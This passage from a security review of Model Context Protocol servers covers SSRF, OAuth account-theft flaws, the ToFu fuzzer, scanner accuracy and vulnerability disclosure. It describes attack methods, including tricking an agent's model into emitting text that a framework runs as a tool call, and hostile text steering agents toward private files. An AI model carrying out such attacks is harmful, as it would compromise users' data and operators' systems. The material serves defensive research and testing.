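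A metadata service normally answers within milliseconds, so the wait of almost 12 seconds looks more like a connection attempt that got no answer. It would still be a flaw that the tool tried to contact an internal address chosen by a stranger, but the credentials might have been out of reach. A busy server could also cause a delay, and a single pair of timings cannot rule that out. Repeating the measurements in random order would help.

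Testers often confirm SSRF by having the server contact a machine they control, which records the request. Corvus includes this test, but it proves little about a tool meant to fetch pages from anywhere. Only content from the internal service would prove that the tool can reach it. Padilla retrieved none, and a tester who did might receive someone's credentials. The maintainer has since restricted the tool to approved sites, so the check was probably missing, but the claim about credentials remains unproven.

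### How many servers require a login

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This figure includes servers that require a fixed token or an access key, although Padilla found that some of these tokens were empty or easy to guess. In the run of 21 July, the only one to count servers requiring no credential at all, 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed their tools this way. Many of the others presumably answered the handshake without a credential but required one when a client called a tool, which would have limited what Corvus could test.

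Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured authentication directly in a larger study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched FOFA and Shodan, sent a handshake to 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that one was not an MCP server.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
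|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or access key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

By these figures, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, well below Padilla's 91.8%. The difference is probably due in part to how each study chose its servers, since Padilla excluded those that refused the handshake with an authentication error. In Sohail's sample, where most servers were on Smithery, only 7 of 76 allowed clients to list their tools without authentication. None of the three studies gives a rate for all remote servers.

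Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal. It gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-61510.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers implement OAuth, which lets a user grant an application access to an account without giving it the password. The application first registers with the service and provides a return address. After the user logs in and approves, the service redirects the browser to that address with a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for an access token. Because so many AI applications use MCP, many services let any application register automatically.

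Automatic registration can enable account theft. An attacker can register an application with a return address they control, then send the victim a login link. If the victim approves, the server sends an authorization code to the attacker, who can exchange it for access to the victim's account. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 114 accepted any return address from an anonymous applicant. Automatic registration is supposed to admit unknown applications, so users depend heavily on the approval page to warn them, but on 72 of the servers that page did not show the return address. 81 servers also did not require a strong one-time secret, which prevents a thief from using a stolen code.

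All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and manual checks confirmed 325 flaws in total. This does not mean that every MCP server with OAuth is flawed, because all 119 supported automatic registration, the feature that caused the most common flaw. Only 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised it, and the researchers then excluded duplicates, broken servers and those closed to outsiders.

Better authentication also makes servers harder for outsiders to examine. Sohail could scan only the seven open servers for tool poisoning, and the scanner classified all seven as safe. The 63 servers that require a login may be better protected against strangers, but their tool descriptions could still be malicious.

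### Servers that disappear

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not appear in the scan three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as preview versions of websites, automated test runs and servers on developers' laptops. If so, someone who finds a flaw may have nobody to notify three days later, and the same code may reappear at another address.

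The rate is probably specific to this survey. A server absent from one scan counted as gone, even if it came back the next day. The number of confirmed servers had also risen from 140 to 464 in the three days before, while candidates rose by only 13%. This suggests Petrel's ability to reach or recognise servers varied between runs.

Other studies found much slower losses among servers listed in registries. Of the 626 servers whose protocol generation Wang and colleagues could determine in October, 68 (11%) were unreachable a month later. Most of those were on one network host where connections failed, and excluding that host, the loss was about 4%. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked servers listed on Smithery every week and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks. Registered servers may last longer than those found by an internet-wide search.

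The servers with the most serious findings were less likely to disappear in Padilla's survey too. Of the 41 rated critical on 21 July, 9 (22%) had disappeared by 24 July. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to expect dangerous servers to go away soon on their own. A server's disappearance also doesn't show that it was fixed, because the operator may have moved it without changing the code.

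### Turning tool descriptions into tests

Padilla's modules look for known kinds of attack. A fuzzer can try a much wider range of inputs, but it needs a way to detect when something has gone wrong. Most fuzzers look for crashes and similar failures. This works for memory errors, which often stop a program, but it misses most of the flaws in MCP tools. For example, if a tool that should open only recipes also opens a shopping list in the next folder, it returns the list and reports success, so these fuzzers record a normal call.

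A fuzzer can recognise such a flaw only if it can identify which inputs the tool should reject. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer of the same name that infers this from the tool's own description. For example, an input schema may specify only that an input is text, while the description adds that the text names a file inside the workspace. This implies that the tool should reject files outside it. The fuzzer treats such statements as security promises and counts a violation when a tool accepts an input that its description implies it must reject.

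ToFu has a library of 74 checks, each linked to a kind of weakness. A language model reads a tool's description and selects the checks that apply. It also decides whether the tool must reject an input that a check flags, may return a harmless substitute such as an empty list, or may accept the input. The model then writes a first set of test inputs, and an ordinary fuzzer varies them, favouring variations that reach new parts of the code. The model does not judge the results. For JavaScript servers, ToFu judges mainly from the response, but for Python servers it can also record which files, network addresses and commands the program uses.

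One worked example is webpage-screenshot-mcp, a JavaScript server with a tool that takes a webpage's address and returns a picture of the page. The server checks only that the input is formatted as an address. The model used the word "webpage" and the rest of the description to select eight checks, and decided that the tool must reject anything they flagged. It then wrote nine test inputs. Some pointed to services on the same machine, one to a cloud metadata service and one to a system file on the server's disk. Others were not addresses, and the tool correctly rejected them.

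The tool accepted the address of the system file, opened it in its browser, and returned a screenshot of the contents with a message that the call had succeeded. Nothing crashed, and the input satisfied the schema. ToFu reported a violation because a check had flagged the address and the tool had not refused it. The researchers repeated the call by hand and found that the tool would display any file its user account could read. When given the address of a folder, it listed the files inside. An attacker who controlled text that an agent reads could use this to bring private files into the agent's context.

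ToFu calls tools directly, whereas in VIPER-MCP's tests an agent often rewrote the attacker's input before it reached the tool. Ananto and colleagues argue that this rewriting is not a reliable protection. In six agent frameworks, they got a model to repeat text that the framework then ran as a tool call, with the attacker's values unchanged. Their published example uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger models may be harder to attack this way. But the framework itself did not check the model's output before running the tool.

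The evaluation covered 273 open-source servers with 3,405 tools, although a full run executed only about 1,500 of them. ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. The researchers rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 verified bugs affected 343 tools in 118 servers.

| Class of verified bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Input repeated in the output without neutralising dangerous characters | 115 |
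| Path traversal | 64 |
| Forged entries in log files | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data sent out of the server | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

More than two thirds of the bugs involve unsafe output or forged log entries, which often do harm only if another program displays or processes the text carelessly. Command injection, path traversal and SSRF together account for 74 bugs. The 118 affected servers are 43% of those tested, but this is not an estimate for MCP servers in general. The researchers kept a server only if at least one of its tools had returned success on a hostile input, which favours servers that validate poorly. They also had to leave out many servers that needed credentials or would not start.

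The ToFu paper tests what each part of ToFu contributes by removing parts one at a time. The resulting counts are of candidates from runs that allowed 60 seconds per tool. Nobody reviewed these candidates by hand, so the counts are not comparable with the 253.

| Version of ToFu | Candidate bugs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system, average of three runs | 430 | |
| First inputs from a fixed list, not the model | 396 | −8% |
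| No selection by the model, only the 11 checks that always run | 311 | −28% |
| No language model at all | 293 | −32% |
| No first inputs | 244 | −43% |

The fuzzer therefore keeps about two thirds of its candidates without a language model, but it loses the more serious ones. Without the model's selection of checks, path traversal candidates fell from about 100 to none. Running all 74 checks on every tool is a poor substitute, because it more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90% of the reports on tools that only this version flagged were false. It also found 13 real bugs that the normal system had missed. Five were in one JavaScript server, for which the model had selected a check that works only in Python.

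ToFu's method also has a limit that better fuzzing would not remove, because it finds only tools whose behavior goes beyond their descriptions. If a tool's description openly offers to run any script, ToFu does not report the tool for running a hostile one, and it does not assess whether the tool should give an agent that much power. A maintainer could also make some violations disappear by rewording the description.

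### Testing servers that belong to other people

Ananto and colleagues ran their servers as local copies in a sandbox. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions it had not opened, and a third started new processes without limit. The same inputs could have done this damage to someone else's live server. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) also ran all its tests on local copies. But a local copy cannot show how an operator has configured the real server, so some questions require contact with other people's systems.

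The studies of live servers limited this contact in different ways. Wang and colleagues sent each server one discovery request and one handshake, plus two requests for the tool list if it supported the new protocol. They paused for a second between requests and never called a tool. *MCPGuard* (2026), which tests whether SDKs follow the protocol, sent 32 public servers one malformed request for each of three checks. That was enough to show that all 32 accepted invalid details about the client or server during the handshake. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts for login tests and stopped before any step that would have taken over another person's account.

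Padilla went further, because Corvus calls tools. To limit the load, Padilla allowed at most three simultaneous connections to each domain on shared hosting platforms and one to each standalone address. The paper's description of Petrel gives no limit for other domains. For tools that run commands, Padilla relied mainly on their names and descriptions and sent only harmless commands that print text. Padilla reports that the tests retained no user data and that maintainers received the findings before publication.

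These rules reduce the risk but do not remove it. Corvus sends test inputs to the tools a server exposes, and a tester who has only a tool's description cannot be sure that calling it will change nothing. Proving a vulnerability can also require exposing some data. Padilla did not read the extra documents returned by the database query, but the server had to send them before anyone could measure the response. Similarly, the open company server had to return some real customer records before Zhou and colleagues could establish that it held them.

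Operators also need a way to object. Wang and colleagues labelled their requests as research but gave no contact address and no way to opt out, which they acknowledge as a limitation. An operator who noticed the traffic could block it but could not easily ask who had sent it or what data they had kept.

The law offers researchers only partial protection. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorization. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, design their work to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. It excludes anyone who looks for flaws in order to extort the operator. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, prevent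 the operator from suing, or apply in other countries. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, as passed in 1990, made unauthorised access an offence with no exception for security research.

Leaving a server open does not clearly authorize strangers to test it. In a 2022 case about a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, a US appeals court reasoned that viewing pages open to everyone is probably not access without authorization. Listing the tools of an open MCP server looks similar. Sending an input designed to alter a database query is much harder to defend on that ground, even if the researcher keeps no data.

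The clearest protection is permission from the operator. Some organisations publish a policy authorising testing within stated limits and promise not to take legal action against researchers who stay within them. But the policy covers only systems the organisation controls. A test call to an MCP server may pass through to a database, a cloud platform or another company's service, whose owner has not agreed to the test.

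## How far scan results and headline figures can be trusted

Published estimates of the share of MCP servers with vulnerabilities range from a few percent to about 70%. Hasan and colleagues obtained a figure near the bottom of this range, 7.2%, using SonarQube. The security company Securin reported the highest, with command injection in 70% of the repositories it scanned. Most of the gap comes from differences in which servers the surveys covered, what they counted as a finding and whether anyone checked the findings.

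### What five surveys counted

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 entries from six registries in summer 2025. Their program, MCPInspect, ran Semgrep, a general-purpose pattern matcher, on the servers' code and checked whether each match fell inside a tool. It reported 833 vulnerable servers.

Dividing 833 by 67,057 gives 1.2%, but MCPInspect did not examine all 67,057 entries. It covered only the four registries that link to code stored elsewhere, mostly on GitHub. Some of those links led to deleted repositories or to servers without tools, and some code could not be parsed. Li and Gao calculated their rates from the 31,058 items that remained, which gives 1.2% for the registry MCP Store and 4.4% for mcp.so. They call these items extracted tools but treat them as servers in the rates. The 833 may also count some servers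 twice, because it is a sum over four registries and some links lead to the same repository.

| Survey | What it scanned | What counted as a finding | Check by a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 repositories with at least ten GitHub stars | Any SonarQube security finding | No test of exploitability | 7.2% |
| Li and Gao | Servers in four registries | Semgrep match inside a tool | 37 of 41 flagged servers confirmed | 1.2% to 4.4%, by registry |
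| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry | Match with a high-severity pattern, including missing authentication | 165 of 294 findings confirmed | 11.1%, or 7.6% after correction |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | Flaw that a person judged exploitable, excluding missing authentication | 93 of 438 reports confirmed | 3.1% to 8.6% |
| Securin | 2,518 repositories | Command injection, method not described | None described | 70% |

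Kraishan's corrected figure of 7.6% is close to the 7.2% from SonarQube, but the two describe different problems. To correct the raw figure, one reviewer read 42 flagged findings from each of seven classes, and Kraishan multiplied each class's rate by the share of those findings that were real. For example, the scanner matched a command-injection pattern in 1.06% of servers, but only 7 of the 42 matches reviewed were real, so the corrected rate is 0.18%. The rate for settings that leave a server open to the network fell by a much smaller proportion, from 9.6% to 6.8%.

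These open settings account for about nine tenths of the corrected total. SonarQube most often found exposed access keys. Oliveira and Fiser told their agent to ignore missing authentication because most MCP servers are known to lack it. Under their definition, Kraishan's 7.6% would fall to about 0.7%.

Kraishan's correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for missed flaws. The reviewer also read 120 files that had raised no alert and found real flaws in two, which Kraishan treats as a small miss rate of 1.7%. But that rate is per file, and the average repository contributed 19 files. If each file independently had a 1.7% chance of containing a missed flaw, about 27% of repositories would contain at least one. Two cases are too few to support that estimate or to show that the scanner misses little.

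Oliveira and Fiser also applied a rate measured on reports to a count of repositories. They confirmed 93 of 2,287 sampled reports as exploitable, or 4.1%, then applied that rate to 19,000 repositories and got about 770. Applied to the roughly 15,000 reports they sampled from, the rate gives about 610 flaws, and one repository can contain several. Their upper limit of 1,650 allows for real flaws that the second agent discarded, so the true number could still fall within their range.

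### A vendor's 70%

Securin describes the command injections in 1,770 repositories as "live, exploitable vulnerabilities", but does not explain in its article how it found them and mentions no manual check. Kraishan's scanner, before any correction, matched command-injection patterns in about 1% of servers. Securin's rate is seventy times higher. Securin may have scanned a different kind of server, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A looser detection rule could explain it, such as one that counted every program able to start another program.

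In the article, Securin also gives 1,101 servers as 26.33% of the total, although 1,101 out of 2,518 is 43.7%. It adds the 973 servers vulnerable to token theft to the 587 without basic authentication and concludes that authentication is broken in 62% of servers. The 62% figure is correct only if no server is in both groups.

Securin also counts old flaws in general-purpose software. It found CVE-2010-4756, a flaw in a basic Linux library, in 868 servers. Developers often package such libraries with a server as part of the operating system files. An outdated copy is worth replacing, but an attacker may not be able to reach the flaw through the server's tools. A count of known CVEs in packaged libraries therefore measures how up to date the packaging is, and it would be high for many kinds of software unrelated to MCP.

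### Entries, repositories, endpoints and installations

Even a perfect scanner would give different rates for different sets of servers. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) crawled six marketplaces in the summer of 2025 whose server listings add up to 47,426. Merging duplicates left 16,950 entries, and the researchers discarded 8,890 of them (52%) as invalid or of low value. The remaining 8,060 servers were about a sixth of the original listings.

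The discarded entries included empty placeholders, unmodified copies of other projects, templates, and projects unchanged for more than 12 months. Guo and colleagues checked 500 entries by hand and found that their filter identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy. Excluding abandoned projects from a security survey is debatable. Many have no users, but a flaw in one that people still run will probably never be fixed.

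| Unit | Example | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | 67,057 in six registries (Li and Gao) | Duplicates, dead links and listings that nobody uses |
| Distinct project | 8,060 after filtering (Guo and colleagues) | How many people run each one |
| Repository | 39,884 (Sun and colleagues) | Servers whose code is private |
| SDK download | More than 700 million in 30 days | Repeated downloads by automated build systems |
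| Reachable endpoint | 640 confirmed (Padilla), over 21,000 estimated (Censys) | Every server that runs locally over STDIO |
| CVE record | 63 for servers, from one search (Sun and colleagues) | Flaws that nobody has found or reported |

CVE records need filtering too, because a raw count of search results overstates how many known flaws MCP servers have. Sun and colleagues searched two vulnerability databases for terms such as "MCP" and got 146 candidate records. They kept 63 after removing unrelated entries, flaws in SDKs and clients, and flaws in servers written in programming languages their system did not support. Similarly, He and colleagues reduced 119 records to 24.

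The number of installations would be the best basis for estimating how many people a flaw affects, but no complete count exists. AgentMarketIndex had install figures for fewer than a third of its listings. OX Security has estimated that there are 200,000 vulnerable instances. Internet scans cannot provide a complete count because they do not reach STDIO servers, which Padilla thinks may make up most deployments.

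A rate per server also counts a server with no users as much as one with a million. The median server in Kraishan's census had one GitHub star. When Kraishan divided the servers into tenths by popularity, the scanner reported high-severity findings in 18.6% of the second-lowest tenth and 7.5% of the most popular tenth. Surveys that exclude obscure servers, as Hasan and colleagues did, may get a lower rate for that reason alone. But popularity is a poor guide to any single server, since the rate rose and fell irregularly between those two groups.

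Other papers also cite these figures with the wrong denominators. The 5.5% rate of tool poisoning comes from a scan of 73 servers, but *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) attributes it to a scan of 1,899. Kraishan warns that surveys with unmeasured accuracy are not comparable, but in the same passage gives the sample size for the 7.2% figure as 1,899 servers instead of 583.

### How often scanners are wrong

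A scanner can flag a secure server or miss a flawed one. Sun and colleagues measured both kinds of error by running three scanners on 260 servers. Half had known flaws. Two security experts had examined the other half and found no exploitable command injection, path traversal or similar flaw.

The team that ran the test built one of the three scanners, VIPER-MCP. Another, MCPSafetyScanner, uses several model-driven agents to probe a running server. The third, from Cisco, used a language model in this test to judge each server from its tool descriptions and other metadata.

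| Scanner | Sound servers flagged, out of 130 | False positive rate | Flawed servers missed, out of 130 | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 | 43.1% | 83 | 63.8% |
| Cisco's scanner | 32 | 24.6% | 95 | 73.1% |
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

MCPSafetyScanner flagged 47 of the flawed servers and 56 of the sound ones, so a server it flagged was slightly more likely to be sound than flawed. Cisco's scanner flagged 35 flawed servers and 32 sound ones, which is barely better than chance. Both tended to treat powerful tools as dangerous. A tool that reads files looks suspicious from its description whether or not its code checks the file path, and the flaws in this test were in the code.

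The test favoured VIPER-MCP in two ways. It mainly covered the kinds of flaw VIPER-MCP looks for, whereas the other two scanners also look for broader risks. Its 130 flawed servers also included 67 that VIPER-MCP itself had found. VIPER-MCP's miss rate on the other 63 may be as high as 15.9%, but that is still far below the other two scanners' miss rates.

The finding of no false positives also has a margin of error. A scanner that wrongly flagged 2% of servers without flaws would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none in a sample of 130. Across nearly 40,000 repositories, a 2% rate would produce about 800 false alarms, although the large scan counted only flaws with a visible effect.

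### Why most alerts can be false

The value of an alert depends on both the scanner's error rates and how common flaws are. Suppose that 72 of 1,000 servers are flawed, matching the 7.2% from SonarQube, and that Cisco's scanner checks all 1,000. With a false negative rate of 73.1%, it finds 26.9% of the flawed servers, or about 19. With a false positive rate of 24.6%, it also flags about 228 of the 928 sound servers.

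The scanner flags about 248 servers in total, and only about 19 of them are flawed. The calculation is:

(72 × 0.269) ÷ (72 × 0.269 + 928 × 0.246) ≈ 7.8%

A server picked at random has a 7.2% chance of being flawed, and an alert raises that chance by little more than half a percentage point. A clean result lowers it only to 7.0%, since about 53 of the 752 unflagged servers are flawed.

The same scanner looked much better on the test set, where 35 of its 67 alerts were correct, because Sun and colleagues had made half of the servers flawed. Researchers often build test sets this way to get enough flawed cases, and this works well for measuring error rates. But the share of correct alerts on such a set does not apply to ordinary servers, where flaws are rarer.

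A scanner's false positive rate matters more when the flaw is rare. Kraishan's corrected rate for command injection is about 2 servers in 1,000. A scanner that found both and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about ten false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to any scanner, but these figures are only illustrative because the 72 per 1,000 comes from a survey that counted different flaws from those in the test.

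Articles about scanners also use "false positive rate" for two different quantities. Cankurt ran Cisco's scanner with its pattern rules on 33 local servers. It raised 27 alerts in ten of them, and Cankurt judged six to be genuine concerns. Cankurt reports a false positive rate of about 78%, which is the share of alerts that were wrong. Sun and colleagues' 24.6% is the share of sound servers that the scanner flagged, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

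Of the 21 false alarms, eight came from ordinary instructions in tool descriptions, such as one telling the model to call a certain function first, which the rules flagged as prompt injection. Ten concerned features that a tool openly offers, such as taking browser screenshots. One of those ten descriptions mentioned script tags only to explain that the tool removes them. In another case, a rule meant to detect theft of personal data matched the word "name" in a tool that returns details of software projects.

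Even the six alerts counted as genuine concerns depend on judgement. Cankurt's article lists a database query tool among them but elsewhere calls the same alert a false positive. Another is a file search that could locate private keys, as any file search with full disk access could. Sun and colleagues would probably not have counted it, because they exclude tools that work as advertised.

### How far scanners disagree

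Scanners that are all fairly accurate should mostly flag the same servers. To test this in *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) gathered 64,611 unique servers and got more than 37,000 of them running, using AI agents to work out what each server needed and repair failed installations. Existing scanners reported 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners were also clearly inconsistent with one another.

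Half or more of the servers may still have a real problem, because one server can have several alerts and needs only one correct alert to be risky. But a label that applies to 97% of servers does little to help anyone choose between them. Pooling results from several scanners makes such high figures more likely. For example, five scanners that each flagged a random half of all servers would together flag about 97%.

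*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) compares five scanners, including the researchers' own SCAN-MCP, on the same 100 servers. SCAN-MCP extracts the code behind each tool, asks a language model to propose ways outside input could cause harm, and discards proposals that the code does not support. For all five scanners, an analyst tried to reproduce each reported flaw in an isolated virtual machine.

| Scanner | Flaws reported | Flaws confirmed | Share confirmed |
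|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco's scanner, reading code | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The scanners' confirmed flaws overlapped little. Among flaws involving a single tool, SCAN-MCP found 105 and AI-Infra-Guard found 70, but only 27 were the same. SCAN-MCP therefore missed at least 43 real flaws, despite having the best record. A user who acted only on flaws that both scanners reported would have addressed 27 of the 148 found in total.

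Scanners also differ in which flaws they can detect. SCAN-MCP confirmed 19 flaws that require two or more tools to run in sequence, for example when one tool writes a file that another later uses. Running only the last tool in each sequence produced none of the 19 harmful effects. Semgrep, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner examined tools one at a time and reported no flaws of this kind.

Some of the difference between scanners is deliberate. When the researchers removed SCAN-MCP's filters, it reported 519 flaws instead of 150, and the analyst confirmed 168 instead of 124. Removing the filters thus added 44 confirmed flaws and 325 false or unconfirmed reports. A maintainer with only an hour to review reports would want the filters on, while a team auditing a critical server might want them off.

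The share of findings that are confirmed depends as much on the standard of confirmation as on the scanner. Only 19% of Semgrep's reports were confirmed here, compared with 90% of the flagged servers that Li and Gao checked. Li and Gao kept only matches connected to a tool and confirmed them by reading the code, without having to trigger the flaw. An analyst using a virtual machine may also fail to confirm a real flaw because the server needs a password or an outside service that is unavailable.

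Counts of confirmed flaws are not directly comparable either. SCAN-MCP's 124 came from 100 servers. Sun and colleagues found 106 in nearly 40,000 repositories, but they counted only new flaws that belonged to three classes and were triggered through an agent. *Agent Smith in Action* includes categories such as weak access control and insecure design, and its analyst called the tools directly rather than through an agent.

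A scanner's name is a poor guide to its accuracy, because one product can use several detection methods. Cisco's scanner flagged 67 of 260 servers when a model judged their descriptions, but made only two reports on 100 servers when it analysed code. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested the scanner's offline pattern rules on attacks that used tampered servers. The rules detected 15.9% of the attacks and had a false positive rate of 16.3%, so an alert was almost no evidence of an attack. In this mode the scanner checks only the tool list, and it missed reworded instructions and changes to a tool's code.

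The same problem affects skills. *After the Party* (2026) examines the public skill registry of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, where three scanners check the listings. The scanners disagreed on 38% of the listings all three had covered (23,702 of 61,990). VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, had the lowest precision, with about half of its flags correct. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners inspect different features under different rules, but a user who sees one warning and two clean results has no easy way to decide which to believe.

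### What scanners remain useful for

Scanners are most accurate when the finding is a fact they can read directly. In Kraishan's labelled sample, 93% of alerts about dependencies without a fixed version were correct, as were 79% of alerts about servers that pass a caller's credentials on to another service. Kraishan suggests that developers could let these alerts block a release automatically. Only 17% of command-injection alerts were correct, so these should first go through an analysis that traces the data, to save people from reviewing false alerts.

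Scanners can also check a server's configuration, but their findings still need a live test. Cankurt ran a scanner called mcp-audit on ten remote servers, and it reported missing authentication in seven. Four of those were open to anyone, while the other three required a login that their configuration did not mention.

Scan results are also useful for comparing a server with its own earlier version, because they only need to show whether something changed. Kraishan found that servers whose registry entries had changed silently had almost three times the odds of a high-severity finding. The changes probably did not cause the flaws, and Kraishan suggests that both reflect careless development. A registry could still use such changes to decide which servers to examine first, without needing their source code.

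A scanner's output is best treated as a list of leads when the goal is to find new flaws. ToFu's 508 candidates yielded 253 verified bugs, a good result for a researcher who expects to check each one. Because scanners' findings overlap so little, running several scanners finds more flaws than running one, as long as someone has time to check the results. VIPER-MCP automates much of that checking and takes about 15 minutes per server on average.

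No scanner can certify that a server is safe. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that mcp-scan detected only four of 120 purpose-built malicious servers. The scanner also has to start a server to examine it, so malicious code can run before the scan finishes. It is therefore safer to scan unfamiliar servers in an isolated environment.

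## Reporting, numbering and publishing a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, a finder who has confirmed a flaw looks for a contact who can fix it, reports it privately, helps the maintainer reproduce it, settles its severity, obtains a CVE number, waits for a fix and then publishes. Any of these steps can fail, and with MCP servers the finder often can't find a contact.

### Contact, report and reproduction

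Projects on GitHub conventionally have a SECURITY.md file that explains how to report a vulnerability. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a risk assessment of open-source MCP servers, notes that not all the projects had one when its researchers tried to report their findings. Maintainers can also turn on GitHub's private reporting, which lets anyone send them a draft advisory privately. If a project has neither, the finder may be left with its public issue list. Padilla used issues with a security label as a fallback. Attackers can read public issues too, so it is safer to ask there for a private contact without describing the flaw. A server known only by its web address may have no issue list.

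A useful report gives the affected package and versions, the class of flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a suggested fix. *MCP-in-SoS* sent each project the file name, line number, severity and a working demonstration for every flaw.

Reproducing the flaw before reporting it saves the maintainer's time. Oliveira and Fiser examined a sample of AI-generated reports and confirmed only about one in 25 as exploitable. Finders sometimes test twice, because the code can change while they wait. GitLab's *GHSA-v6wj-c83f-v46x* (2026), which records a command injection in the server package @profullstack/mcp-server, lists validations on 21 April 2026 and a week later. The entry is dated 9 May.

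A maintainer may reply to a report but not accept it. Anthropic set aside Cyata's first report on its Git server until the researchers could show more serious harm. It also closed a report from the security blogger felixbillieres as a duplicate of an issue it was already tracking. That report, described in *responsible disclosure*, concerned the official Python and TypeScript SDKs, which did not check that login details came from the service they named. Someone who reports a duplicate usually cannot see the first report or learn when a fix is due. The blogger published a full technical account. Maintainers sometimes regard the behavior as intended, as Microsoft did for one of the three reports in OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*. The other two received CVE numbers.

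### Severity scores and CVE numbers

The finder normally proposes a CVSS score, which depends partly on the version of the standard used. OSV's *GHSA-frq9-3hp2-xvxg* (2025) describes an SSRF flaw in the Markdownify MCP server, which converts web pages and files to plain text. The record lists scores of 7.4 (high) under CVSS version 3 and 6.9 (medium) under version 4. Switching versions can therefore change a count of "high-severity" flaws even when the software stays the same.

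CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organizations that may assign CVE numbers and publish records within an agreed scope. Many are software companies that cover their own products. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* give each authority the first opportunity to number flaws within its scope, so anyone else who wants to assign a number must first contact the most appropriate authority. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* traces this requirement to version 4.0, which took effect in August 2024.

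This right of first refusal protects companies that have become CNAs, but it does little for the single developer behind a typical MCP server, who is not a CNA. That developer can request a CVE number from GitHub, which is a CNA, through a draft advisory. If the developer doesn't respond to a report, the finder can request a number from a CNA with a broader scope.

One of these is VulDB, a vulnerability database. According to its *CVE Numbering Authority*, VulDB first asks the responsible CNA, if there is one, to accept, reject or dispute the report. If the CNA accepts, it takes over the case. If it rejects or disputes the report, VulDB continues with the assignment itself, so a supplier's refusal does not necessarily keep a flaw out of the public record.

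CNAs of last resort handle requests that no other authority covers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* allow them to save effort by skipping notification of suppliers that are not CNAs, so a developer could first learn of a flaw from its public record. The rule is understandable given the number of requests these bodies receive, but it leaves the finder solely responsible for telling the developer privately.

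A CNA can reserve a CVE ID before it publishes anything. The finder, the maintainer and scanning tool developers can then use the same ID in their drafts, while the public sees only that the ID is reserved.

### Deadlines such as 90 days

Many finders set a publication date when they send the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized a 90-day deadline, which Padilla also used.

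The main argument for a fixed deadline is that without one, a maintainer can postpone the fix indefinitely while users run software they might have disconnected had they known about the flaw. Keeping the flaw secret also protects users less with each month, because someone else may find it. This is a realistic worry for open-source MCP servers, now that VIPER-MCP can audit one in about 15 minutes. A uniform deadline also spares the finder from negotiating separately with every maintainer and makes it harder for a large company to get special treatment.

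The main argument against a disclosure deadline is that it cannot produce a fix. If the maintainer is ill, busy or gone, publishing on day 90 describes the flaw to attackers while users have no fix to install. Users can stop running the server, but only if they hear about the flaw. Volunteer maintainers may also reasonably object to a timetable designed for companies with paid security teams.

Cyata's work on Anthropic's Git server supports both sides. If Cyata had published 90 days after its first report, on 22 September 2025, its account would have appeared just before the release that removed git_init and twelve weeks before the fix for the other two flaws. While Cyata waited, nobody could use its account to exploit the flaws, but users ran the server for almost six months without a warning.

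*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorted maintainers' responses to 53 flaws in MCP tools into four groups.

| Maintainers' response | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority fix | 33 | 62.3% |
| Low-priority fix | 8 | 15.1% |
| Reply but no fix | 9 | 17.0% |
| No reply | 3 | 5.7% |

The paper reports a time to fix of 37.3 days, presumably an average over the 41 flaws that maintainers repaired. This suggests that 90 days is enough for most maintainers who intend to act. However, the paper counts from the earliest public report, so an attacker could have read about the flaw throughout that time. The figure doesn't measure how the same maintainers would have responded to a private report with a deadline.

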